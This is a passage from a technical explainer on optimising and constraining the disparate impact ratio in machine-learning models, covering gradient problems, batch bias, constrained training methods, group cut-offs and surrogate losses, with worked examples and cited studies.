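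They tried the method on the COMPAS data on defendants, training a model on each of 20 random splits. For one small group, a fixed limit of ten percentage points on the difference in rates found unfairness in about half of the splits, while their own test found none in any split. Their test is more consistent, which they present as an advantage, but a test with too little data will consistently find nothing even if the group is treated badly. For small groups, an auditor should publish the counts and the interval, rather than a blank cell or the words "not significant", so that later audits can add to them.

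## Why is the ratio hard to optimise directly?

An auditor computes the ratio after a model has made its decisions, but a developer may want to train the model to keep the ratio high. One way is to add λ × (1 − ratio) to the training loss, where the weight λ sets how much a low ratio counts relative to prediction errors. Training would then use the gradient of the ratio, estimated from small random samples of the data. The cut-off, the division and the minimum in the ratio's definition make this difficult, and a model can have a perfect ratio and still be useless.

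### Decisions have no slope

As an applicant's score rises, the decision stays at "reject" until the score reaches the cut-off, then jumps to "select". A group's selection rate is the average of these decisions, so it also changes in jumps. In the invented table, group D has 50 applicants, so its rate can only move in steps of 0.02, and each step changes its ratio against A by 0.04.

Suppose that the cut-off is 0.50 and that the best rejected applicant from D has a score of 0.47. A training step that raises this score to 0.48 brings the applicant closer to selection but leaves the selection rates and the ratio unchanged. The gradient of the ratio is therefore zero and can't guide further training steps. At the cut-off, the ratio jumps and has no gradient.

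Ordinary training avoids this because the usual loss depends on the score, not the decision. For an applicant who would do well in the job, the standard loss is −ln(score), which falls from 0.755 to 0.734 when the score rises from 0.47 to 0.48.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, point out that changing a classifier does not change the ratio as long as everyone stays on the same side of the decision boundary. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, call limits on selection rates piecewise constant and therefore unsuitable for gradient-based methods. Developers usually replace each decision with a smooth surrogate, such as the predicted probability, but the ratio computed from the surrogate may differ from the ratio computed from the decisions.

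### A published example

In *Fairness-Optimized Synthetic EHR Generation for Arbitrary Downstream Predictive Tasks*, Bin Tarek, Poulain and Beheshti (2024) trained a model to generate artificial hospital records. They then trained a second model on a mix of real and artificial records to predict whether patients would be alive at their next visit. They wanted the second model to treat ethnic groups more equally, so the generator's loss adds a fairness loss, weighted by λ, to its errors in predicting the medical codes in each record.

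The paper's pseudocode for disparate impact counts each patient's codes with a predicted probability above 0.5 and averages the counts within each ethnic group. It then divides the first group's average by the second's and uses |1 − ratio| as the loss. Raising a probability from 0.3 to 0.4 changes no count, so the gradient of this loss is zero almost everywhere, and multiplying the loss by a larger λ leaves it at zero. In some cases the method instead uses the ratio measured in the second model. If the program just adds that number to the loss, it is a constant and also contributes no gradient to the generator.

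The division also covers only one of the ten pairs that the data's five ethnic categories form. It uses the first two groups, which depend on the order of the labels.

The table gives the average ratio for the second model on data from a Boston hospital, with standard deviations in brackets. These ratios can exceed 1 because the lower rate is not always the numerator. Both mixtures contained 2,500 artificial records.

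| Real records | Real records only | Mixture, no fairness loss | Mixture, with fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.39 (0.66) |
| 2,500 | 0.98 (0.05) | 0.97 (0.04) | 1.20 (0.20) |
| 5,000 | 0.99 (0.02) | 0.98 (0.03) | 1.10 (0.09) |

Real records alone gave the ratio closest to 1 in every row, so there was little disparity to remove, and the fairness loss made the results worse and far more variable. With 2,500 real and 2,000 artificial records, the ratio averaged 1.03, close to the ideal of 1, but its standard deviation was 0.44. Individual runs could easily have had ratios of 0.6 and 1.5, both of which fail the four-fifths rule. For a second hospital, two of the six rows of ratios are identical to the first hospital's, probably because of a copying error.

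Bin Tarek and colleagues had more success with another measure, the share of actual positives that the model identifies in the group where it does worst. With 2,500 real records, this share was 0.51 for real records alone, 0.17 for the mixture without the fairness loss and 0.75 for the mixture with it. A loss without a gradient is unlikely to have changed the generator so much, so the program they ran probably differs from the pseudocode. But anyone who implements the pseudocode as printed will get a fairness loss that has no effect on the generator.

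### Small rates, large derivatives

Replacing the decisions with smooth quantities does not remove the division. For a lower rate a and a higher rate b, the derivative of the ratio a/b is 1/b with respect to a and −a/b² with respect to b.

| a | b | Ratio | 1/b | −a/b² | Change in ratio if a rises by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2 | −1.6 | 0.002 |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 10 | −8 | 0.01 |
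| 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 100 | −80 | 0.1 |

The ratio is the same in every row, but its gradient is 50 times larger in the last row than in the first. A λ that works for a model selecting half of all applicants may overwhelm the prediction errors in a model selecting 1%. Selection rates also shift during training, so the same λ can be too weak at the start and too strong later. Using the logarithm of the ratio does not help, because its derivatives are 1/a and −1/b, which are 125 and −100 in the last row.

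Padala and Gujar (2018), in *FNNC*, proved that two classifiers with almost identical outputs can have arbitrarily different ratios. Suppose one classifier gives everyone in both groups a 1% chance of selection, so its ratio is 1. A second classifier lowers that chance to 0.01% for one group, so its ratio is 0.01, although no output has changed by more than one percentage point. For differences in selection rates, they could limit how far results on new data would stray from those in training, but their method gave no such limit for the ratio. In their experiments the ratio behaved about as well as the other measures, and they suggest that the extreme cases may not occur in practice.

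*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) recommends differences over ratios, partly because ratios grow very fast when few people get the positive outcome. But a model can shrink the difference just by lowering every group's selection rate. If it halves rates of 0.40 and 0.50 to 0.20 and 0.25, the difference falls from 0.10 to 0.05, while the ratio stays at 0.80. For this reason, Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) divide by the overall rate in their fairness loss in *fairret*.

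*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) keeps the ratio but sets a floor under the denominator, because negligible fluctuations can dominate a ratio of two tiny rates. It puts the higher rate on top, so the floor shrinks the measured gap. The disparate impact ratio puts the lower rate on top, so the same floor would widen the measured gap. For example, rates of 0.008 and 0.01 with a floor of 0.05 under the denominator give 0.16 instead of 0.80. A floor for the disparate impact ratio would have to apply to both rates, and using one means deciding that gaps below it do not matter.

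### What a small batch shows

Models usually train on batches, using a new small random sample of the data at each step. An ordinary loss is an average over people, so its value in a random batch is unbiased, meaning right on average, and the batch errors cancel over many steps. A ratio of two batch averages is generally biased, so its errors do not fully cancel.

The average ratio over batches can differ from the true ratio. Suppose one group's selection rate is 0.40 in every batch, while the other's is 0.40 in half of the batches and 0.60 in the rest, so its true rate is 0.50. The batch ratios are 1 and 0.67, which average 0.83, but the true ratio is 0.80. Dividing by a rate that varies between batches raises the estimate here, but always dividing a batch's lower rate by its higher one lowers it. In a batch of 64 people split evenly between two groups with equal selection rates of 0.3,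 the expected lower rate divided by the expected higher one is about 0.74, so training would try to correct a gap that does not exist. Predicted probabilities vary less than yes-or-no decisions, so using them reduces this error but does not remove it.

Using the difference instead of the ratio only partly solves the problem. The difference between two groups' averages is unbiased as long as both groups appear in the batch, but its absolute value is biased. In the same example, the absolute value averages about 0.09 when the true difference is zero.

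More training does not remove the bias. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) states that simply running a fairness method on batches does not converge and may produce unfair models. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that the sample estimate of a different penalty is also biased. Several earlier methods that trained on batches had no guarantee of converging because their gradients had no straightforward unbiased estimate, according to *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues, 2021).

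Small groups make the ratio even harder to optimise. A group that makes up 3% of the data is missing from 0.97⁶⁴, or 14%, of random batches of 64, and the program must then skip the group or divide zero by zero. Another 28% of batches contain exactly one member of the group, so its selection rate is either 0 or 1. Even group D, which makes up a tenth of the applicants in the invented table, has no selected members in about one batch in six, and the ratio is then 0.

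The hospital records are a more extreme case, because the generator trained on batches of ten. Of the 5,000 patients in the Boston sample, 165 were Asian, so about 71% of random batches would contain no Asian patients. Only about one batch in 30 would contain all five ethnic categories.

Larger batches help. With 256 people per batch, a group that makes up 3% of the data is missing from only about one batch in 2,400, though a typical batch still has only about eight of its members. Padala and Gujar used batches of 500 or 1,000 to get reasonable estimates, but batches that large may not fit in memory for a large model.

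Evidence on how much batch size matters in practice is mixed. *FairNVT* (2026) compares batches of 256, 128 and 64 for a fairness loss that relies on group averages within each batch. The results barely changed when the groups were men and women, split 57% to 43%. With age groups split 77% to 23%, smaller batches reduced accuracy but improved fairness scores, probably because the model's predictions were closer to random guessing. Adding up gradients from several small batches before each update reduced the noise, but it cannot remove the bias because the program still computes the loss separately on each batch.

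*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that varying the batch size from 32 to 1,024 on seven datasets had a minor and inconsistent effect on fairness. This would make sense if batch noise matters mainly when the loss itself depends on the averages of small groups.

### One pair at a time

The all-pairs ratio for the invented table is D's rate divided by A's. Its gradient is 2 with respect to D's rate, −1.04 with respect to A's, and zero with respect to B's and C's. C's ratio against A is 0.64, which also fails the four-fifths rule, but raising C's rate slightly would not improve the all-pairs ratio. With the 14 combinations of race and sex in New York's rule, the rates of 12 groups would have zero gradient at any given training step.

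If training raises D's rate to 0.32, C and D tie for the lowest rate. When D's rate is just below 0.32, the ratio responds to changes in D's rate but not C's, and just above 0.32 the reverse is true. The gradient therefore jumps at the tie, and training has to raise the two groups' rates in turns.

In small batches, the worst pair also changes by chance. If decisions matched the invented table, a typical batch of 64 would include about 13 applicants from C and six from D. C would have the lower observed rate in about 40% of batches, so training would often work on the wrong pair.

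The neighbour ratio is also a minimum and has the same problems, but the worst pair may consist of different groups, and changing a middle group's rate can now raise one ratio and lower another. In the order A, B, C, D, the ratios of B to A and of C to B are both exactly 0.80. Raising B's rate improves the first ratio and lowers the second, with slopes of 2 and −2, so no change to B alone can help. Raising only C's rate does not help either. At 0.36, it is closer to B's, but D's ratio to C falls to 0.72. Training would have to change at least two rates at once. For example, raising B's rate to 0.402 and C's to 0.323 lifts the neighbour ratio to 0.803, but the gradient at any point depends on only one pair.

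### Perfect ratios from useless models

A model has a ratio of 1 if it selects everyone, selects people by lottery or, by the usual convention, selects nobody. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) makes the same point about penalties on the difference in rates, using two people from different groups who each have some probability of a good outcome. Without a penalty, the best decisions treat the two alike for half of all possible pairs of probabilities. As the penalty's weight approaches its maximum, the best decisions treat them alike for every pair.

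The health-records experiments may show something similar. At the largest weight, λ = 1.5, the ratios were between 0.99 and 1.00, with smaller standard deviations than at any other weight. But the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.22 and 0.24, compared with 0.46 to 0.55 at λ = 0.5. In the worst-off group, the model identified only 15% of actual positives.

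Training can also raise the ratio by lowering the selection rate of the best-off group, which researchers call levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this does not directly benefit the worse-off groups. The employer in the invented table could reach an all-pairs ratio of 0.80 by selecting eight more people from C and seven more from D. It could reach the same ratio by selecting 35 fewer people from A and 12 fewer from B, with no change for anyone in C or D.

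The ratio's gradient favours selecting more people from D over rejecting more from A. One extra selection from D raises the ratio by 0.04, while one fewer from A raises it by only about 0.005, because A has a higher selection rate and four times as many applicants. Which of the two happens in training also depends on the prediction errors, and rejecting more people from A may reduce accuracy less.

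The ratio can fall even when every group is better off. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) gives an example for differential fairness, in which a model correctly identifies 50% of qualified people in the worst-off group and 60% in the best-off. If a new model raised these to 55% and 70%, both groups would benefit, but the ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.79. The paper adds that levelling down barely affects overall accuracy when there are many intersectional groups, since most people belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off group. The accuracy part of the loss would therefore do little to prevent it.

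### Where the non-convexity comes from

Researchers often call the ratio non-convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and optimising over a convex set is usually much easier. Zafar and colleagues give non-convexity as the main reason for not using the ratio directly. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) traces the non-convexity to the step from scores to decisions. The rates themselves do not cause it.

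For two groups, a ratio of at least τ means that

p₁ ≥ τp₂ and p₂ ≥ τp₁.

Both conditions are linear, so the pairs of rates that satisfy them form a convex set. For example, the rates (0.40, 0.50) and (0.10, 0.08) both have a ratio of 0.80, and their midpoint, (0.25, 0.29), has a ratio of 0.86. The set is also a cone, because multiplying both rates by the same positive number doesn't change their ratio. With four groups, the all-pairs ratio requires 12 such conditions and the neighbour ratio requires six. In both cases, the rates that satisfy the conditions form a convex cone.

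*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) contains an equivalent result in terms of error rates. As in Feldman and colleagues' work, an observer guesses each person's group from the decision. The ratio condition then becomes a linear inequality in the observer's two error rates. If the classifier may make random choices, these error rates are also linear in the classifier, so finding the best randomised classifier is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

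The difficulty arises when we treat the ratio as a function of a model's parameters instead of the selection rates. Suppose one group has two people with scores of 1 and 4, another has two people with scores of 2 and 3, and the only parameter is the cut-off.

| Cut-off | First group's rate | Second group's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

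Cut-offs of 0.5 and 2.5 both give a ratio of 1, but a cut-off of 1.5, halfway between them, fails the four-fifths rule, so the set of acceptable cut-offs is not convex. If the employer instead tossed a coin for each applicant to choose between the first two cut-offs, both groups would have a selection rate of 0.75 and the ratio would be 1. If two models meet the rule, the average of their decisions also meets it, but a model with the average of their parameters may not. A neural network has the same problem with far more parameters. Buyl and colleagues note that training a non-convex model remains a non-convex problem even when the fairness condition is linear in the classifier's output.

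Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) show in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* that the problem is much easier when the search runs over selection rates. They train separate classifiers for each group, one for each possible number of selections, and choose the best combination. For the invented table there are about 156 million combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all. The chosen combination is the global optimum among these classifiers if, for fixed numbers of selections, the loss never falls when errors rise. A loss that adds a ratio penalty to the errors meets this condition, because the numbers of selections determine the ratio. But the method must use each person's group to make decisions, which Dwork and colleagues note is illegal in some places for tasks such as hiring.

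*Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization* (Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai, 2018) gives an algorithm that optimises almost any function of a few groups' error rates without a separate classifier for each group, provided that another algorithm can minimise a weighted sum of those rates. The function must not change too steeply, which excludes a ratio penalty when rates can approach zero. The condition p₁ ≥ τp₂ avoids this problem because its slope is constant.

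Their loan example shows that a penalty can make the problem non-convex again even when the achievable rates form a convex set. The objective adds prediction errors to the squared gap between women's and men's shares of approved loans. Because the example has equal numbers of women and men, that gap depends only on the ratio r of their approval rates, as (1 − r)/(1 + r). The objective has a local minimum that is not the best solution, and gradient-based training could get stuck there. In this example, the approval rates are exactly equal only if every loan is rejected.

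As of 2025, there was no full solution for neural networks even under simpler constraints. Kliachkin and colleagues required groups to have similar average losses, which are continuous, instead of similar rates. They still found no algorithm guaranteed to work when training uses random batches, the constraints are inequalities and the network is neither smooth nor convex.

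## Can the ratio be imposed as a constraint instead?

The ratio can be imposed as a constraint for most kinds of model, provided that the final system may make some decisions at random. The developer looks for the most accurate model whose ratio is at least a threshold τ, such as 0.8. With a penalty, the developer instead chooses a weight λ, and cannot tell from it what the ratio will be. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, prefer constraints for this reason. A requirement of "at least 80%" also means the same thing however many other requirements the developer adds, while the weights of several penalties can interact in unexpected ways.

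### Counting the conditions

For K groups, a ratio of at least τ means that p(i) ≥ τp(j) for every ordered pair of different groups i and j, which gives K(K − 1) linear conditions. Constraining the neighbour ratio takes only 2(K − 1), two for each adjacent pair.

A small trick makes the all-pairs ratio almost as cheap. Add one extra number u, a ceiling on the selection rates, and require for every group that

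τu ≤ p(i) ≤ u.

The training program chooses u along with the model. If all the rates lie in this band, the lowest is at least τu and the highest is at most u, so their ratio is at least τ. Conversely, any model with a ratio of at least τ meets the conditions when u is set to its highest rate.

| Groups | All pairs | All pairs, with a ceiling u | Neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
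| 4 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 14 | 182 | 28 | 26 |
| 70 | 4,830 | 140 | 138 |

Comparing neighbours therefore saves only two conditions, and it gives a much weaker guarantee.

Training programs usually meet such conditions only approximately. If D's rate falls short of 0.8 times A's rate by ε, the ratio is 0.8 − ε/p(A). A shortfall of 0.01 gives a ratio of 0.78 when A's rate is 0.50, but 0.30 when A's rate is 0.02. A model that selects few people therefore needs a much smaller tolerance for this shortfall. Cotter and colleagues give a similar warning about precision (the share of selected people who deserved selection), which is also a ratio. They add that it is hard to predict how well such a condition will hold on new data.

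### Mixing models

A randomised classifier picks one of several models at random for each applicant. Each group's selection rate is the average of the models' rates for that group, weighted by how often the system uses each model, and the error rate averages in the same way. The conditions are therefore linear in the weights. The invented example below has two models and two groups.

| System | Higher rate | Lower rate | Ratio | Errors |
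|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 20% |
| Model 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Model 1 for 4/9 of applicants, model 2 for 5/9 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.80 | 23.3% |

Neither model alone is the best way to reach 0.8. Model 1 fails, and model 2 makes more errors than necessary.

### A series of weighted training runs

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* how to find such a mixture with ordinary training software. They give each condition a multiplier that sets the penalty for violating it, then proceed as follows.

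1. Give every condition the same multiplier.
2. Convert the multipliers into a weight for each person in the training data, and train a model to minimise the weighted errors.
3. Measure the model's selection rates. Raise the multipliers of the conditions it violates and lower those of the conditions it meets with room to spare.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep all the models. Stop when neither a different model nor different multipliers would improve the result by more than a small set amount.

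The final system picks one of the stored models at random for each applicant.

Before any adjustment, every mistake adds 1 to the loss. Suppose D's selection rate must be at least 0.8 times A's, and the multiplier on this constraint is 0.04. D makes up a tenth of the 500 applicants in the invented table, so the loss from selecting someone from D falls by 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.40. A makes up four-tenths, so the loss from selecting someone from A rises by 0.8 × 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.08.

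| Mistake | Cost in group A | Cost in group D |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting someone who would do well | 0.92 | 1.40 |
| Selecting someone who would not | 1.08 | 0.60 |

With a multiplier of 0.12, the reduction for D would be 1.20. Selecting anyone from D would then lower the total cost, so the program would relabel D's unsuitable applicants as people to select and give them a small weight.

The two-model example shows why the method keeps every model. Model 1 violates the condition by 0.10, and model 2 meets it with 0.08 to spare. When the multiplier is below one-third, model 1 has the lower total cost, and its violation raises the multiplier. Above one-third, model 2 has the lower total cost, and the multiplier falls again. Training keeps switching between the two, and over many rounds it uses model 2 five-ninths of the time, which is the best mixture.

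Each round is a complete training run, so the method takes a lot of compute for large models. The number of conditions matters much less, because the theoretical limit on the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of conditions. Going from 12 conditions to 182 only doubles the limit. The method needs each person's group only during training.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the resulting mixture is close to the most accurate one that meets the conditions, if the training software finds the best weighted model. The conditions hold only approximately for new people, and the error typically shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is about twice as large for D, with 50 applicants, as for A, with 200.

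They tested the method on four datasets, including COMPAS and American census data on incomes, and compared it with three older methods. It generally matched or beat them, and in most cases it greatly reduced disparity while reducing accuracy only slightly. But these tests limited the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate. The method can also handle ratio conditions because they are linear, but the results do not show how well it reaches a ratio of 0.8.

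Random decisions are hard to defend to a rejected applicant, who might have been selected on another try. To get a single fixed model, Agarwal and colleagues suggest training models for a grid of multipliers and choosing one. Two groups require a search over one multiplier, but four groups require a search over three, which they considered too computationally demanding.

### Searching over bands

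*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) works with the all-pairs ratio itself. Its method tries many values of the ceiling u. With τ = 0.8 and a tolerance of 0.01, it uses 80 overlapping bands. For each band, it finds the most accurate classifier that keeps every group's rate inside the band, then returns the best of the 80 classifiers. The number of bands does not depend on the number of groups, but it multiplies if the developer sets several fairness requirements at once.

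The problem inside each band is easy to solve. The method first estimates each applicant's probability of a good outcome and probability of belonging to each group. It then needs only one multiplier per group, and finding the best multipliers is a convex problem.

The tolerance allows lower ratios when rates are low. In the 41st band, which runs from 0.40 to 0.5125, the ratio is at least 0.78. In the fifth, which runs from 0.04 to 0.0625, it can fall to 0.64, and in the first, which starts at zero, it can fall to zero. Bands whose limits grew by a fixed percentage would avoid this problem.

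For selection rates, the search over bands is unnecessary, because u can be one more variable in a linear program. The bands are more useful for measures such as the false discovery rate, the share of selected people who turn out to be unsuitable. The denominator of that rate depends on the model's decisions, so p(i) ≥ τp(j) is no longer linear, but we can still write fixed limits on each group's rate as linear conditions.

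In tests on the income data, a model without constraints was 83% accurate and had a ratio of 0.33 between women and men. The constrained models reached higher ratios than the three rival methods, and the ratio was almost always close to the one requested. Their accuracy stayed above 75%, but a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about as accurate, since about three-quarters of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less. Celis and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the very simple model they used to estimate the probabilities.

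### Exact rates for the multipliers, smooth rates for the model

Neural networks are trained with gradients, which selection rates don't provide. One remedy is to replace the rates with smooth surrogates throughout the conditions. But the multipliers then adjust to the surrogates instead of the actual rates, so the final model may violate the real condition or satisfy it by more than required.

Cotter and colleagues use the surrogate only to adjust the network. At each step, the program follows the gradient of the training loss plus the smooth version of each condition times its multiplier. It then computes the actual selection rates, from decisions rather than probabilities, and uses these to raise or lower the multipliers. If the surrogate gives a ratio of 0.85 but the decisions give 0.75, the multiplier keeps rising. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*,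 an earlier account of the method, notes that the model also has more room to be accurate because it does not have to satisfy the surrogate conditions.

The network still tends to oscillate as the multipliers change, so the method saves snapshots during training and ends with a mixture of them. Cotter and colleagues prove that m conditions never require more than m + 1 snapshots, so the 12 pairwise conditions for four groups need at most 13. Alabi and colleagues reach a smaller number by counting rates instead of conditions. Only the four selection rates and the overall error rate matter here, and by their argument a mixture of six models can match any larger mixture on all five rates.

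The guarantees assume a procedure that reliably finds a nearly optimal network at each step. Cotter and colleagues use ordinary gradient training, which is not guaranteed to do so, and *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) acknowledges the same gap between theory and practice. Cotter and colleagues also tried keeping a single network, without guarantees.

Later researchers mostly extended these methods. *Fair Regression* (2019) adapted the weighted training runs to models that predict a number, by considering whether each prediction exceeds each of a series of thresholds. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) added differential privacy. Other researchers worked out the form of the best possible solution, which makes parts of these methods unnecessary.

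### A separate cut-off for each group

If every applicant's true probability of success were known, the most accurate classifier, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, would select everyone above 0.5. *The cost of fairness in classification* shows that the most accurate classifier under a fairness condition applies a separate fixed cut-off to each group, if it may use each person's group. For example, the costs in the table for A and D amount to cut-offs of 0.54 for A and 0.30 for D.

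The example below uses invented scores to work this out for A and C. The scores are accurate probabilities, so 45% of applicants who score 0.45 would do well.

| Score | A's applicants | C's applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.65 | 55 | 18 |
| 0.55 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.35 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 70 | 56 |

A cut-off of 0.50 selects 100 people from A and 32 from C, as in the first table, for a ratio of 0.64. The employer can expect about 63 mistakes among the 300 applicants. No shared cut-off raises the ratio to 0.8 unless it selects everyone.

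Selecting someone with a score of 0.45 adds 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 expected mistakes, and selecting someone with a score of 0.40 adds 0.20. Rejecting someone with a score of 0.55 also adds 0.10, but it closes less of the gap, because one fewer selection from A lowers 0.8 times A's rate by only 0.004, while one extra selection from C raises C's rate by 0.01. Making the changes in order of expected mistakes added per unit of gap closed, lowest first, closes the gap with the fewest added mistakes.

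| Policy | Selected from A | Selected from C | Ratio | Extra mistakes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.50 for both | 100 | 32 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.554 for A, 0.365 for C | 95 | 38 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Change C's cut-off only | 100 | 40 | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| Change A's cut-off only | 80 | 32 | 0.80 | 5.0 |

The best pair of cut-offs results in 1.4 extra mistakes, which lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point. Compared with changing only C's cut-off, it avoids a tenth of a mistake but takes jobs from five people in A. That small gain in accuracy is a poor reason to choose it, and an employer with enough vacancies would probably prefer the third row.

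Higher thresholds lead to more mistakes. In this example a ratio of 0.7 adds 0.3 mistakes, 0.9 adds 2.8 and exact parity adds 5.3. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that when disparity is measured as a difference in rates, each further reduction of the same size adds at least as much error as the one before. *The cost of fairness in classification* has a similar result, with the caveat that it does not cover the ratio.

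Using different cut-offs by race or sex may itself be unlawful in hiring. If the classifier may not use the group, the best cut-off for an applicant is the average of the group cut-offs, weighted by the applicant's probability of belonging to each group, as estimated from the other inputs. With the same multiplier as above, an applicant with an estimated 70% chance of belonging to C would face a cut-off of 0.7 × 0.365 + 0.3 × 0.554 = 0.42, whatever the applicant's actual group. Because these estimates are imperfect, reaching the same ratio requires a larger multiplier and reduces accuracy more.

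Yang and colleagues extend these results to any number of groups, including intersectional ones. Their ratio compares each group with the overall rate, so the limit would have to be about 0.91, not 0.8, to guarantee the four-fifths rule at the invented table's overall rate of 0.41. A developer can apply their theory by estimating the probabilities and adjusting the cut-offs afterwards, or by training a new model whose loss sets a separate penalty for each applicant. Training a new model often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness, especially on COMPAS, the smaller of their two datasets. Adjusting the cut-offs takes less computation, because changing the multipliers requires no retraining.

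### Cut-offs in eight settings

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, published in September 2026, tests group cut-offs using the ThresholdOptimizer from the open-source package Fairlearn. Its eight evaluations cover criminal justice, incomes, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care, education and a benchmark collection, and two of them use the same law school data. For each evaluation, the study trained three standard models and used the tool to choose cut-offs for two or three of them, to equalise selection rates in one run and error rates in another.

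The tool also randomises between cut-offs for some people, so the same person could have received different decisions in identical runs. Results varied between these runs until the study fixed the random seed.

The study divides the rate of one chosen group by that of another, so its ratios can exceed 1. The results are for one type of model, with cut-offs chosen to equalise selection rates.

| Prediction | Groups compared | Ratio before | Ratio after |
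|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | Minority / majority | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Defaulting on a consumer loan | Lowest / highest income quarter | 2.78 | 0.97 |
| Defaulting on a farm loan | Partnerships / corporations | 0.65 | 1.04 |

All three ratios moved close to 1. But for consumer loans, the model went from predicting default for under 4% of borrowers to predicting it for about 40% of every income group, twice the actual rate of 20%. As with the farm loans, low-income borrowers reached parity because the model flagged everyone far more often.

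The fairness condition is probably not the main reason the tool flagged more borrowers. The tool chose cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters as a group the same weight as all other borrowers, while the original models used a cut-off of 0.5. *The cost of fairness in classification* shows that the best cut-off for balanced accuracy equals the overall rate of the outcome, which is 0.20 for the consumer loans and 0.05 for the farm loans. The tool would therefore have flagged many more borrowers even without the fairness condition. The study reports that it changed both the cut-off rule and the fairness condition at once and did not run the comparison that would separate their effects.

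The study also reports the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. Where this gap started above 0.2, the tool narrowed it in nine of 14 cases. Four of the five failures came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and reported gaps such as 0.857 and 0.571 are six-sevenths and four-sevenths, so they probably compare only those eight people. When groups of fewer than 30 people are excluded, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases.

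The last failure came from choosing cut-offs on the same data used to train the model. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, fits its training data almost perfectly, so its scores on that data are a poor guide to its scores for new people. On the education data, cut-offs chosen this way widened the gap from 0.235 to 0.363. When the cut-offs were chosen on data the model had not seen, the gap fell to 0.007.

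When the difference between groups started below 0.05, the tool widened it in three of four cases, and the study advises developers to check the difference before using such a tool. But all four cases are loan models that flagged very few borrowers, which keeps any difference small. The consumer-loan model was far from fair by the ratio, since it flagged poor borrowers 2.78 times as often as rich ones. A developer who followed the advice and looked only at the difference would have left that model uncorrected.

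Extra linear conditions can prevent shifts like these. Cotter and colleagues describe a limit on the overall share of positive decisions, which could have held the consumer-loan model at 20%. They also describe a "no lost benefits" condition, under which no group's selection rate may fall below its rate under the system being replaced. For the employer in the invented table, meeting both this condition and a ratio of 0.8 would require eight more selections from C and seven more from D, so no model could do it with only the original 205 jobs to fill.

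## Which smooth substitutes are used in training, and do they deliver the ratio?

Even when exact selection rates set the multipliers, training a neural network still requires a smooth function. Many developers use the smooth function throughout, as a penalty or a constraint. The simplest substitutes depend little on the selection cut-off, so a model can satisfy them and still have a very low ratio. Sharper substitutes follow the ratio much more closely, but most published tests measure differences between groups, not whether the ratio reached 0.8 on new data.

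### Distance from the decision boundary

Zafar and colleagues proposed the best-known substitute. The decision boundary separates the people a model selects from those it rejects. Let d be a person's distance from it, positive on the selected side, and let z be 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else. The substitute is the covariance between the two,

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) dᵢ,

where N is the number of people and z̄ is the group's share of them. Training minimises the ordinary loss while keeping the covariance between −c and c. For a linear model this problem is convex, and the finished model does not need to know anyone's group.

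A little algebra, which Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, set out, shows what the covariance measures:

covariance = z̄(1 − z̄) × (average d in the group − average d outside it).

The covariance therefore compares average distances, not selection rates. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives the same condition by replacing each yes-or-no decision with a straight-line bound, and shows that the cut-off cancels out.

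The factor z̄(1 − z̄) makes the limit looser for small groups. With c = 0.01, the average distances may differ by up to 0.04 if the group is half of the data, but by up to 0.11 if it is a tenth. For a trait with several values, Zafar and colleagues limit one covariance per value, each comparing one group with everyone else.

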